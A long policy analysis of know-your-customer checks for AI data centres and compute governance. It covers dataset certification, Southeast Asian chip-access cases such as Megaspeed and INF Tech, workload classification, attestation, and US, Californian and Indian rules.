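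For the dataset, an auditor would want a list of sources, with the date each was collected, the licence or other legal ground for using it, and a note of any personal data. The record might also have to flag sensitive subjects. Biden's order, for example, set a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. An auditor couldn't read all of a large dataset, so they would have to sample it and search it with software. Sixty terabytes of text is around ten trillion words, which would take one person about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Much of the text would come from websites that state no licence, so the certifying body would need to decide in advance whether a missing licence meant failure.

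A hash would tie the certificate to the files. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file. The auditor would write the hashes on the certificate, and the operator would recalculate them when the files arrived. A match would show that these were the files the auditor had approved, without the operator having to read them.

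*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the cables would hash the traffic and give an auditor only the hashes. The auditor could later pick some at random and demand that the company submit the original data to a secure facility, where computers would check the data against the hashes without showing the auditor the contents. If a company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks would expose it about 96% of the time. The company would have to store all the data for as long as the rules required. The hashes would show only whether the company had reported truthfully, so separate rules would be needed to define what it was allowed to do.

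Changes after entry are hard to handle because training continually changes the model. Developers also fix bugs, drop bad data and add new data partway through. Some of the data may not exist when the run begins, as when a model learns from its own attempts at a task. A certificate that expired whenever a hash changed would be useless within days, but one that allowed any change would let a customer present a harmless dataset and swap it later. A workable rule would probably let the customer record small corrections in a log, which someone would have to read, and require fresh approval for a new data source, a new purpose or much more compute than declared.

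Even a well-kept certificate would list what went into a model but give little information about what the model can do. Egan and Heim note that it is hard to predict which dangerous abilities a model will develop. Before training, an auditor could enforce a rule against unlicensed books or pathogen sequences, but could not certify that the model would be unable to help someone attack a power grid. A finished model is easier to check, because auditors can test it and use the hash to identify exactly the model they tested. Checks would therefore be simpler in the Compute South countries, where data centres mostly handle finished models.

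### Why check at the data centre, and the objections

The main argument for these checks is that they are more precise than controls on chips. A few chips in Chinese hands would not worry the US government, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster. When compute is rented, the operator keeps the chips. It can allow a university to use a thousand of them, refuse a military laboratory and reverse either decision the next day. Heim and Egan therefore advised the US government to hold off on restricting whole countries. The government could instead monitor who was using how much compute and tighten the rules quickly if a real danger appeared.

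An operator can stop a training run, but developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and a customer who has downloaded the latest copy can continue elsewhere. The check is therefore most useful early in a run, which is a reason to act on the warnings rather than wait for the threshold.

Critics of KYC in banking often point to its cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They reply that banks have to check every customer, whereas only a handful of companies would reach 10²⁶ operations, and those spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. That was a good answer in 2023, but it gets weaker as more customers cross a fixed threshold, and it does not apply to a government that wants to check every foreign customer whatever its size. Egan and Heim also expected the paperwork to be light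 because a new US law was about to make companies report their beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from that duty.

Some cloud companies might say they already investigate anyone who places an order this large. Heim and Egan answer that firms under pressure to make a profit tend to do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common scheme would give the government consistent reports.

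Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on what the operator checks. Identity and chip-hours reveal little about a customer's methods, as Egan and Heim say, but a rival may be able to infer from the size of an order how ambitious the next model is. A check on code and data exposes more, because somebody has to examine a developer's most valuable property. The operator would be a poor choice of examiner, since companies such as Google and Microsoft build AI products that compete with their customers'. An independent auditor would be better, and in future "confidential computing" may let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

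KYC checks also raise fears of surveillance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which judged KYC for cloud companies incompatible with other rules, notably on privacy. Foreign customers have reason to worry about where the records would end up. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. They reply that the checks would cover a few large companies, and that privacy law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protects individuals. But Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of individual managers and owners.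 Heim and colleagues more convincingly suggest that operators should report to the government of the customer's own country when that country is an ally, and that the allies should then exchange some of the information.

Strict checks could also drive customers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one operator can spread its work over several others, or over several countries. Heim and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten operators with enough chips and keep each share below the threshold. It could also train a model partway with one operator and then move it to the next. To catch this, Heim and colleagues would have operators monitor how fast a customer is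 computing as well as its total. Heim and Egan would let operators compare lists of customers near the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. US competition law might hinder this, since the operators are rivals.

Customers who leave for another country are harder to stop. Heim and Egan expect laws that require data to stay in a country, and the need to be near users, to hold some of them back in the short term. Over the longer term, they want countries with large data centres to adopt a common standard, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, with the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort. They warn that if the United States acted alone, its cloud companies might reorganise to put their overseas data centres under foreign ownership, out of reach of American rules.

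## Can an operator tell who is using its chips, and for what?

An operator knows which company pays it and how many chip-hours that company buys. It knows much less about the people behind the company, and even less about the programs they run. Cases from Southeast Asia in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the paying customer can be far removed from the actual user, although in several of them someone in the chain apparently knew who the user was.

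### Customers behind customers

A subsidiary, like the Singapore firm in the hypothetical Malaysian case, is the easiest customer to trace to its owner, at least if the company registries are open. A reseller is harder, because it has real customers of its own and may sign them up after it has passed the operator's check. An intermediary can also buy chips, install them in a landlord's data hall and run them for one large client. It is then the operator, and must check a client that may provide most of its income. The landlord, the server maker and the chip designer may never deal with that client.

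The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain in the autumn of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips that a company in Jakarta operated. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Aivres then sold 32 server racks, each holding 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million.

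PC Gamer wrote that the chips ended up in China, while Tom's Hardware described Chinese use of chips operated from Jakarta. The second account fits the rest of the story better, since a company that rents out servers normally keeps them. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish report from Telepolis, adds that Indosat bought the racks only after it had found its Chinese customer. If so, Indosat knew who would use the chips without a KYC check, but no rule required it to refuse.

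Egan and Heim's scheme would probably not have supplied that rule, because it covers only customers above a compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 2,304 of these chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, would need roughly 500 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried in November, named Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese companies using the same route to train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. It cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge, and neither company responded to requests for comment. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated, which US export rules then allowed. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted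 sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. Chinese law kept private data in the country, so developers still had to train a model there if they were adapting it to a local client's own records.

The scale of this business is uncertain. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leased about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) also quotes a source familiar with DayOne, a large landlord there, who said that TikTok, ByteDance's video service, made up less than 40% of DayOne's customer bookings and used ordinary processors at its sites, which would make the lease irrelevant to AI training. Both figures may be right, since the first covers the whole state and the second only DayOne's bookings. Neither shows how many AI chips ByteDance used.

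### Megaspeed and its Malaysian arm

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian unit Speedmatrix came under scrutiny in November 2026, faces two allegations that many reports conflate. One is that it let Chinese companies remotely use Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The other is that it shipped chips to China. Export law treated remote use and shipment differently for years, and proving each requires different evidence.

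Some of the facts are public. Malaysia's trade ministry confirmed that Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and AI chips, which it could import without a permit (The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Company records also tie Speedmatrix to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) cites an agreement of 18 June 2024 in which Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge, still active on 11 November 2026, gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations.

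The remote-use allegation comes from The New York Times, which cited five people familiar with the arrangement. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes how it allegedly worked. Alibaba committed to becoming a customer, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money from investors. Megaspeed then bought the chips, and landlords such as the Malaysian company YTL housed them. Alibaba and its own customers used the machines over fibre-optic cables through Singapore. Three people identified Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer.

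YTL called claims that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. It described its service as colocation, so it could have housed Speedmatrix's servers without knowing who logged in to them. Its denial therefore does not settle whether Alibaba used the chips. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, analysed computer systems connected to YTL's network at the site and found Alibaba's name on some of them, including software for monitoring data centre equipment remotely. This suggests Alibaba may have used the chips, but a name on a system does not establish who ran which chips.

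On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related firms on the Entity List, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say it had established that any of them had done so. An unnamed person quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and that such payments are common between data centre firms and their customers. Alibaba called Apex's listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, which leaves open whether Alibaba rented computing power.

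The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed remains unproven. US agencies have investigated the company since 2024, and Singapore has its own inquiry. Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips in filings about a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but no evidence that Megaspeed had sent them there (IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that US officials, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry replied that any visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company.

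Even a thorough inspection would have tested only one of the allegations. An inspector can find out whether chips have left the building by counting servers and comparing serial numbers, but the count would be the same if an engineer in Hangzhou were using every chip remotely. To catch remote use, the inspector would need Speedmatrix's customer contracts, payments and login records, which belong to the intermediary.

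Several companies had reasons to check who was using the chips, even without a Malaysian rule requiring it. Nvidia required its cloud partners to supply some KYC information and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The limit shows that Nvidia expected its partners to have Chinese customers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after US officials asked it for its sales records. Bridge Data Centres, a landlord, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after the US investigation had begun. DayOne started to end Speedmatrix's lease on 18 megawatts only after the blacklisting, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs*. Eighteen megawatts could power about 14,000 H100s in ordinary eight-chip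 servers. All three companies acted after a government had taken an interest, so these cases provide little evidence that private checks alone would have caught the arrangement.

A blacklist is simpler to apply than a KYC check, but operators still have to match its names to real companies. Malaysia told its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven firms on a US blacklist. The list placed three of them in Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry pointed out that one, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary. A new company with a new name would not appear on the list until somebody connected it with the listed firms.

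### Sixty hard drives

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded spreadsheets, images and video clips from the drives, trained a model and took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, for The Wall Street Journal, but did not name the developer or the data centre.

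Huang and Lin put the data at 80 terabytes, which the engineers had decided to carry because sending that much over the internet could take months. The transfer would take 74 days at 100 megabits a second, but about 18 hours at ten gigabits a second. So either the engineers expected a line far slower than ten gigabits, or there was more data than 80 terabytes.

An operator that watched only its network for a large transfer from China, or for logins from Chinese addresses, could have seen neither while the engineers were working in the building. A recorder on the outside cables, like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, would also miss data that arrives on a drive unless it covered the ports inside. The engineers carried the results home too, though these were small enough to send in an ordinary overnight transfer. To close the gap, an operator would need to check visitors' passports, log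 the storage devices they bring and set rules on who may plug one in. It could not treat hand-carried data alone as evidence of wrongdoing, because cloud companies have long accepted shipped drives from customers with very large datasets.

Better records would have helped only if the operator had wanted them. The developer had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. Late that year, when Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of end users, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Norway's customer records would have shown only the Malaysian firm. Egan and Heim's check would have required the data centre to identify the firm's owners,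 but the data centre had suggested the arrangement itself.

Nobody has shown that the trip broke a law. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it was checking whether anyone had breached domestic rules, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry also said that Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. At eight chips each, the 300 servers the developer used would hold 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, so a check that began at that threshold would not have covered this customer either.

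### What the operator can see of the work

How much an operator knows about the work depends on what it rents out.

| Service | What the operator can observe | What it normally cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Power draw, heat, visitors, and the volume of traffic on any lines it supplies | Which chips are busy, what software they run, who logs in remotely |
| Whole machines for rent | All of the above, plus the type and number of chips, the hours each machine is on, and traffic between machines | Anything inside the customer's operating system |
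| Virtual machines, where customers share hardware | All of the above, plus processor use, memory use and storage | The contents of memory and files, which it could often read but promises not to |
| A managed training service | All of the above, plus the size of each job, its start and end, and the software tools it uses | Contents that the customer encrypts with its own keys |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. A colocation landlord may meter each rack separately or only the whole hall, and its lease could include a right to inspect. A customer that rents whole machines may install the operator's monitoring software, which shows the operator how busy the chips are. But the table shows why YTL and Speedmatrix would have known such different things about the same chips.

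Encryption hides the contents of a message from anyone without the key, but an operator can still see how much data moves, when, and between which machines. These patterns differ between training and inference.

When thousands of chips train a large model together, each calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the data. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and begin the next step. This tends to produce heavy, regular traffic between machines and power draw that rises and falls across the whole group at once. Saving a copy of the model also writes a large file to storage. Once the dataset has arrived, little needs to pass between the cluster and the outside world.

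Inference for a popular chatbot tends to produce another pattern. Requests arrive from outside at all hours, with more during the day in the users' countries. A small group of chips handles each batch of requests without waiting for the rest of the cluster, so the groups' activity is not synchronised. Text takes up very little space, so the volume of outside traffic is a poor guide by itself, and its timing is more useful.

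Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that operators could probably recognise a large training job, but they listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Ordinary customers have no reason to disguise their work, so a classifier tested on them would look better than it was. A customer with something to hide can change the pattern the classifier looks for, and how well the check works then depends on how much computing the disguise wastes.

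Large training runs are so rare that an accurate classifier can still flag mostly the wrong customers, even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom are training models that they should have reported, and its classifier is right about 95% of each group. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 499 of the other 9,980, so fewer than one in 25 flagged customers would have done anything reportable. If the company first set aside everyone who rented too few chips to matter, and 100 customers remained, the same classifier would flag the same 19 and only four others. The chip count, which comes straight from billing, would therefore remove almost all the false flags.

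That approach works better for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations than for the Southeast Asian cases, because a government that wants to find every Chinese developer renting 2,000 chips has to search through many more customers.

Some work falls between the two patterns. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up a large share of the computing, so an operator could mistake much of a training project for a service to users. The same problem arises when a company uses one model to write training text for another. Conversely, a firm that runs a model over millions of stored documents overnight keeps its chips steadily busy with no users waiting, which can resemble training.

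Splitting work among operators weakens classification as well as compute counts, because each operator may classify its own part correctly and still miss the project it belongs to. Splitting one run over distant sites makes the chips wait longer for each other's results and is harder for the developer's engineers to manage. Experiments, data preparation and the generation of attempts are much easier to split, because the pieces don't need to exchange data constantly. Since better monitoring by one operator would not solve this, operators would have to compare customer lists, as Heim and Egan suggest, and the lists would have to name the real owners.

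### Proving a claim without showing the files

A cloud company encrypts customers' files in storage and on the network, but an ordinary chip computes on unencrypted data. In principle the operator, or an intruder with its privileges, could read the data at that point. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area and encrypts what leaves it, so even the operator's administrators cannot read them. Nvidia has offered a version for AI chips since the H100.

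Memory encryption alone leaves the operator knowing less than before. If a court asked it to inspect a suspect's memory, it would find only encrypted data. Regulators can instead use a companion feature, attestation, to verify which program a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a job starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with the key. Anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and can compare the hash with that of a program they have already examined.

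An auditor could use this to test a customer's declaration. The customer and the auditor would first agree on a program that reads the training data, checks it against a list of approved sources, trains the model and reports only whether the data passed and how many operations the program performed. The chip would then attest that an unaltered copy of this program had produced the report. The operator would learn the result without seeing the data. Heim and colleagues expected such services to need further research before customers could prove such detailed facts.

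The method depends on more than the chip. Somebody has to examine the agreed program, and the customer will want to change it whenever its engineers find a bug. A large run uses thousands of chips, and all of them have to attest, as do the links between them. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the company that made the key, and for most advanced AI chips that company is American. A Malaysian or Chinese regulator would have to trust Nvidia about what its chips had signed. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from servers with this kind of protection by attaching inexpensive equipment to their memory. The threat is greatest where the customer or its intermediary holds the machines, as Speedmatrix did.

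An attested report also covers only the job that produced it. A customer could prove that one run used approved data and do something different on other chips. To look for such gaps, the operator can compare its metered chip-hours with those covered by the customer's proofs. A customer running 2,400 chips continuously uses about 1.73 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its proofs account for 1.2 million, more than half a million remain unexplained. The operator can make this comparison without access to the customer's files, but a colocation landlord with no meter on the chips cannot.

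Some methods need no special chips. A developer can save copies of its model throughout training, record a hash of each and log the order in which it used the data. An auditor then picks a few stretches of training at random and repeats them on computers in a secure facility, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matches the next. Chips can round numbers slightly differently between runs, so the auditor has to decide in advance how close a match to accept.

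Suppose the log divides a run into 100 stretches and the developer has lied about the data in ten of them. An auditor who repeated five stretches at random would have about a 42% chance of exposing the lie. Repeating twenty would raise the chance to about 90%, but would mean redoing a fifth of the training. The auditor's computers still have to read the data, so the developer must trust the facility even if no person looks at the files. A regulator could reserve such a test for a few very large runs. If a newly registered company rents 300 servers, finding out who owns it would cost far less and would probably be more informative.

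## Which laws have required such checks, and what became of them?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to find out who owns their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trains a very large AI model. The department has not finalised the proposal. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty that year, but the governor vetoed it. India has required data centres to keep customer records since 2022, though mainly to investigate cyberattacks. Several countries also restrict which data may leave them, which in effect limits the datasets a foreign data centre can receive.

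### The American proposal on cloud customers

The idea of requiring cloud providers to verify their customers began as a measure against hackers. In the SolarWinds breach, revealed in 2020, attackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, shortly before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign account holders. The White House presented the order as a response to foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, recount that the effort then stalled under President Biden amid resistance from the industry.

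Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, revived the project and added two duties. Cloud companies would have to make their foreign resellers check customers too, and report foreigners who rented compute to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce combined the requirements of both orders in one draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

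Under the draft, a provider would collect basic details from everyone who opened an account, to tell foreigners from Americans, and then verify the identities of the foreigners and any foreign beneficial owners. The draft defined a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim did. The provider could verify identities using documents, other methods or both. It would also need a written policy on when to refuse, restrict or close the accounts of customers it could not identify. Egan and Heim had wanted providers to collect the numbers of government identity documents, but Commerce left these out because it thought verifying them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

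The identity check had no minimum size, which is the biggest difference from Egan and Heim's scheme. It would apply to a free trial account as much as to a cluster of 50,000 chips, and even to proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. That made sense for catching hackers, who may need only one cheap server, but it meant checking a very large number of people who had nothing to do with AI.

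AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the draft's definitions in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A US person included any company organised under American law, together with its foreign branches. Commerce proposed to leave out foreign subsidiaries, as several commenters had asked. In the hypothetical Malaysian case, the American company would not have had to check the Singapore firm, because it runs the site through a subsidiary registered in Malaysia, which owns the chips. It would have had to do so if it ran the site as a branch.

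Avoiding the checks by going through a reseller would have been harder. Commerce could not easily punish a foreign reseller, so it would have punished the American supplier instead. The supplier would have had to ensure that each reseller had its own identification programme, and to give Commerce a written copy within ten days if asked. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not fixed a fault, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, pointed out that the supplier would also have had to drop a reseller if keeping it "otherwise increases the risk" of misuse, and questioned how anyone would write that into a contract.

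The reports on AI training formed a separate part of the draft. A provider would have 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a model of concern. The report would give:

- the customer's identity, owners, payment details and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of operations, and the start and end dates;
- the type of AI chip;
- how the customer protected the trained model, and any breach in the past four years that had exposed a model or its code.

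Commerce left the definition of a model of concern to later rules and mentioned a compute threshold only as one possibility. Its definition of what a provider "knew" included awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. In the hard-drive case, the Malaysian data centre suggested that its Chinese customer work through a local firm. An American company that did the same could not have claimed ignorance.

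The draft's worked examples also show who reports when several companies are involved. In one, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines it keeps in another firm's facility, and the American company reports the run. In another, an American investor buys a stake in a foreign company with computing credits, and must report if it has reason to believe the company will use them to train such a model.

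Commerce could also order providers to ban or limit accounts. An order could name a foreign person or cover everyone in a country where many people used American cloud services for attacks, or resold them to attackers. Gilbert + Tobin found the power over whole countries extraordinary because it would affect many legitimate users. Providers would have had 180 days to comply. Commerce had justified the rule by arguing that hackers move quickly from one set of rented servers to the next, so an order's targets would probably have moved on long before the deadline.

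No final rule followed. Allison and Triolo had thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop the proposal, and Gilbert + Tobin had expected it to take effect in 2024 more or less as written. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports, but his own 2021 order survived. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a March notice, lists it among the measures still supporting the emergency. Commerce therefore still has instructions to require identity checks, perhaps including some by resellers, since the 2021 order mentions people who sublet cloud services.

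The proposed rule seems to be dormant. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year does not mention it. That document covers only the department's most important plans, so the omission does not prove that the department has withdrawn the rule.

### California's clause, and India's rule

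Senate Bill 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Most of it concerned developers, but one clause covered operators of computing clusters, defined as linked machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at maximum speed. Operators would have had to check any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

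India's rule is older and much broader. In April 2022 the country's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, to keep verified records of their customers.

| | US proposal, January 2024 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | India's directions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers | Foreign ones, of any size | Those using enough compute to train a covered model | All |
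| Owners | Anyone with substantial control or 25% | Not listed | The customer's "ownership pattern" |
| Payment | Means and source | Means and source | Not listed |
| Purpose | Not for the identity check | Business purpose, and whether the customer means to train a covered model | Reason for hiring the service |
| Online traces | Internet addresses, with the time of each access | The same | Addresses allotted, and the address and time of sign-up |
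| How long to keep records | 2 years after the account closes or the last access | 7 years | 5 years after the customer leaves |
| Outcome | Unfinished | Vetoed | In force |

The California clause was closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than the federal draft was. It covered Americans as well as foreigners, exempted small customers, and required operators to ask about a customer's purpose and to be able to shut down everything the customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that rules based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the bill as a whole, but the objection also applies to the clause, which used the same threshold.

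Later laws have placed duties on AI developers instead of data centre operators. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also regulate developers. Rules for developers apply whether they rent chips or own them, which closes a gap that worried Egan and Heim. But the regulator then depends on what the developer reports, without the cloud company's billing records that it could have used as a check.

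India's experience is the best available evidence of how companies respond to a customer-records law that applies to everyone. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country in 2022 instead of keeping the records. Their business was hiding who their users were, so they had more reason to leave than a cloud company would. An AI data centre is also much harder to move than a few rented servers. The directions don't mention compute or AI models. An Indian operator must ask why a customer is hiring its machines, but does not have to report a large training run.

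Norway's customer records are narrower still.

### Limits on how much compute a country could buy

A government can also limit the chips a country receives, regardless of who later rents them. The United States tried this in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, compares the rule to wartime rationing.

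The rule measured chip allowances in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including Malaysia, each had a standard allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

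That comes to about 50,000 H100s for a whole country over three years. At the 40% utilisation Heim and Egan assumed, that many chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The allowance would therefore have let a middle-group country host one very large training run, but not many at once.

A buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of a country's allowance. Large cloud companies from the United States and its closest allies could also apply for a trusted status that let them build abroad under company limits instead. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. The Malaysian site's chips would then have counted towards the operator's 7% and not towards Malaysia's allowance.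 The operator's nationality therefore mattered a good deal, even though the rule controlled chip exports.

An allowance of this kind does not show who uses the chips. Without some other rule to prevent it, a Chinese developer could have rented every chip allotted to Malaysia. The framework therefore attached security and know-your-customer conditions to its larger allowances.

BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, but the text stayed in the regulations. Morgan Lewis warned in February 2026 that this administration or a later one could still enforce it, so relying on the announcement when planning a data centre was risky. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 in a new rule on remote access to chips, where it noted that it had never enforced the old one (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote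 Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Commerce had also drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

Some of the customer checks remained after the rations ended. When the Trump administration authorised chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for the licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the automatic refusal of some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis, an exporter seeking such a licence must make sure that the company receiving the chips screens its own customers, so that nobody on an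 American blacklist or with links to a foreign military can use them remotely. This is a legally binding know-your-customer duty for data centres, but it applies only to chips sold on those terms, and the American government enforces it through the exporter.

In May 2025 BIS also published a list of warning signs for chip exporters. One is a cloud company that cannot rule out that some of its users are headquartered in China. BIS advised exporters to look more closely at any data centre able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough for about 8,000 H100s. Guidance like this does not itself create a duty, but an exporter that ignores a warning sign may later be treated as having known about a violation. Morgan Lewis describes a $140 million penalty from July 2025 that rested on "reason to know".

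None of this made it generally illegal for an operator in Malaysia to rent chips to a Chinese company. BIS had long advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm alert, calls this advice widely cited. Under this advice, lawyers could call INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta legal even though American rules barred selling the same chips to a company based in Shanghai. BIS supported a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, before it changed its position in November 2026.

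### Controls on moving a model abroad

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on AI models themselves. A company would have needed a licence, or an exemption, to send the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to another country. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt. A related provision extended the control to some models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

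A developer who runs a model in a foreign data centre has to copy its weights onto machines there, which is an export. A licence requirement for weights therefore works as an entry check on models, although the developer has to apply for the licence and the data centre operator does nothing. If the developer keeps the weights at home and foreign users reach the model over the internet, only questions and answers cross the border, so no weights are exported. The control, classification number 4E091, was removed with the rest of the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists its removal among the changes.

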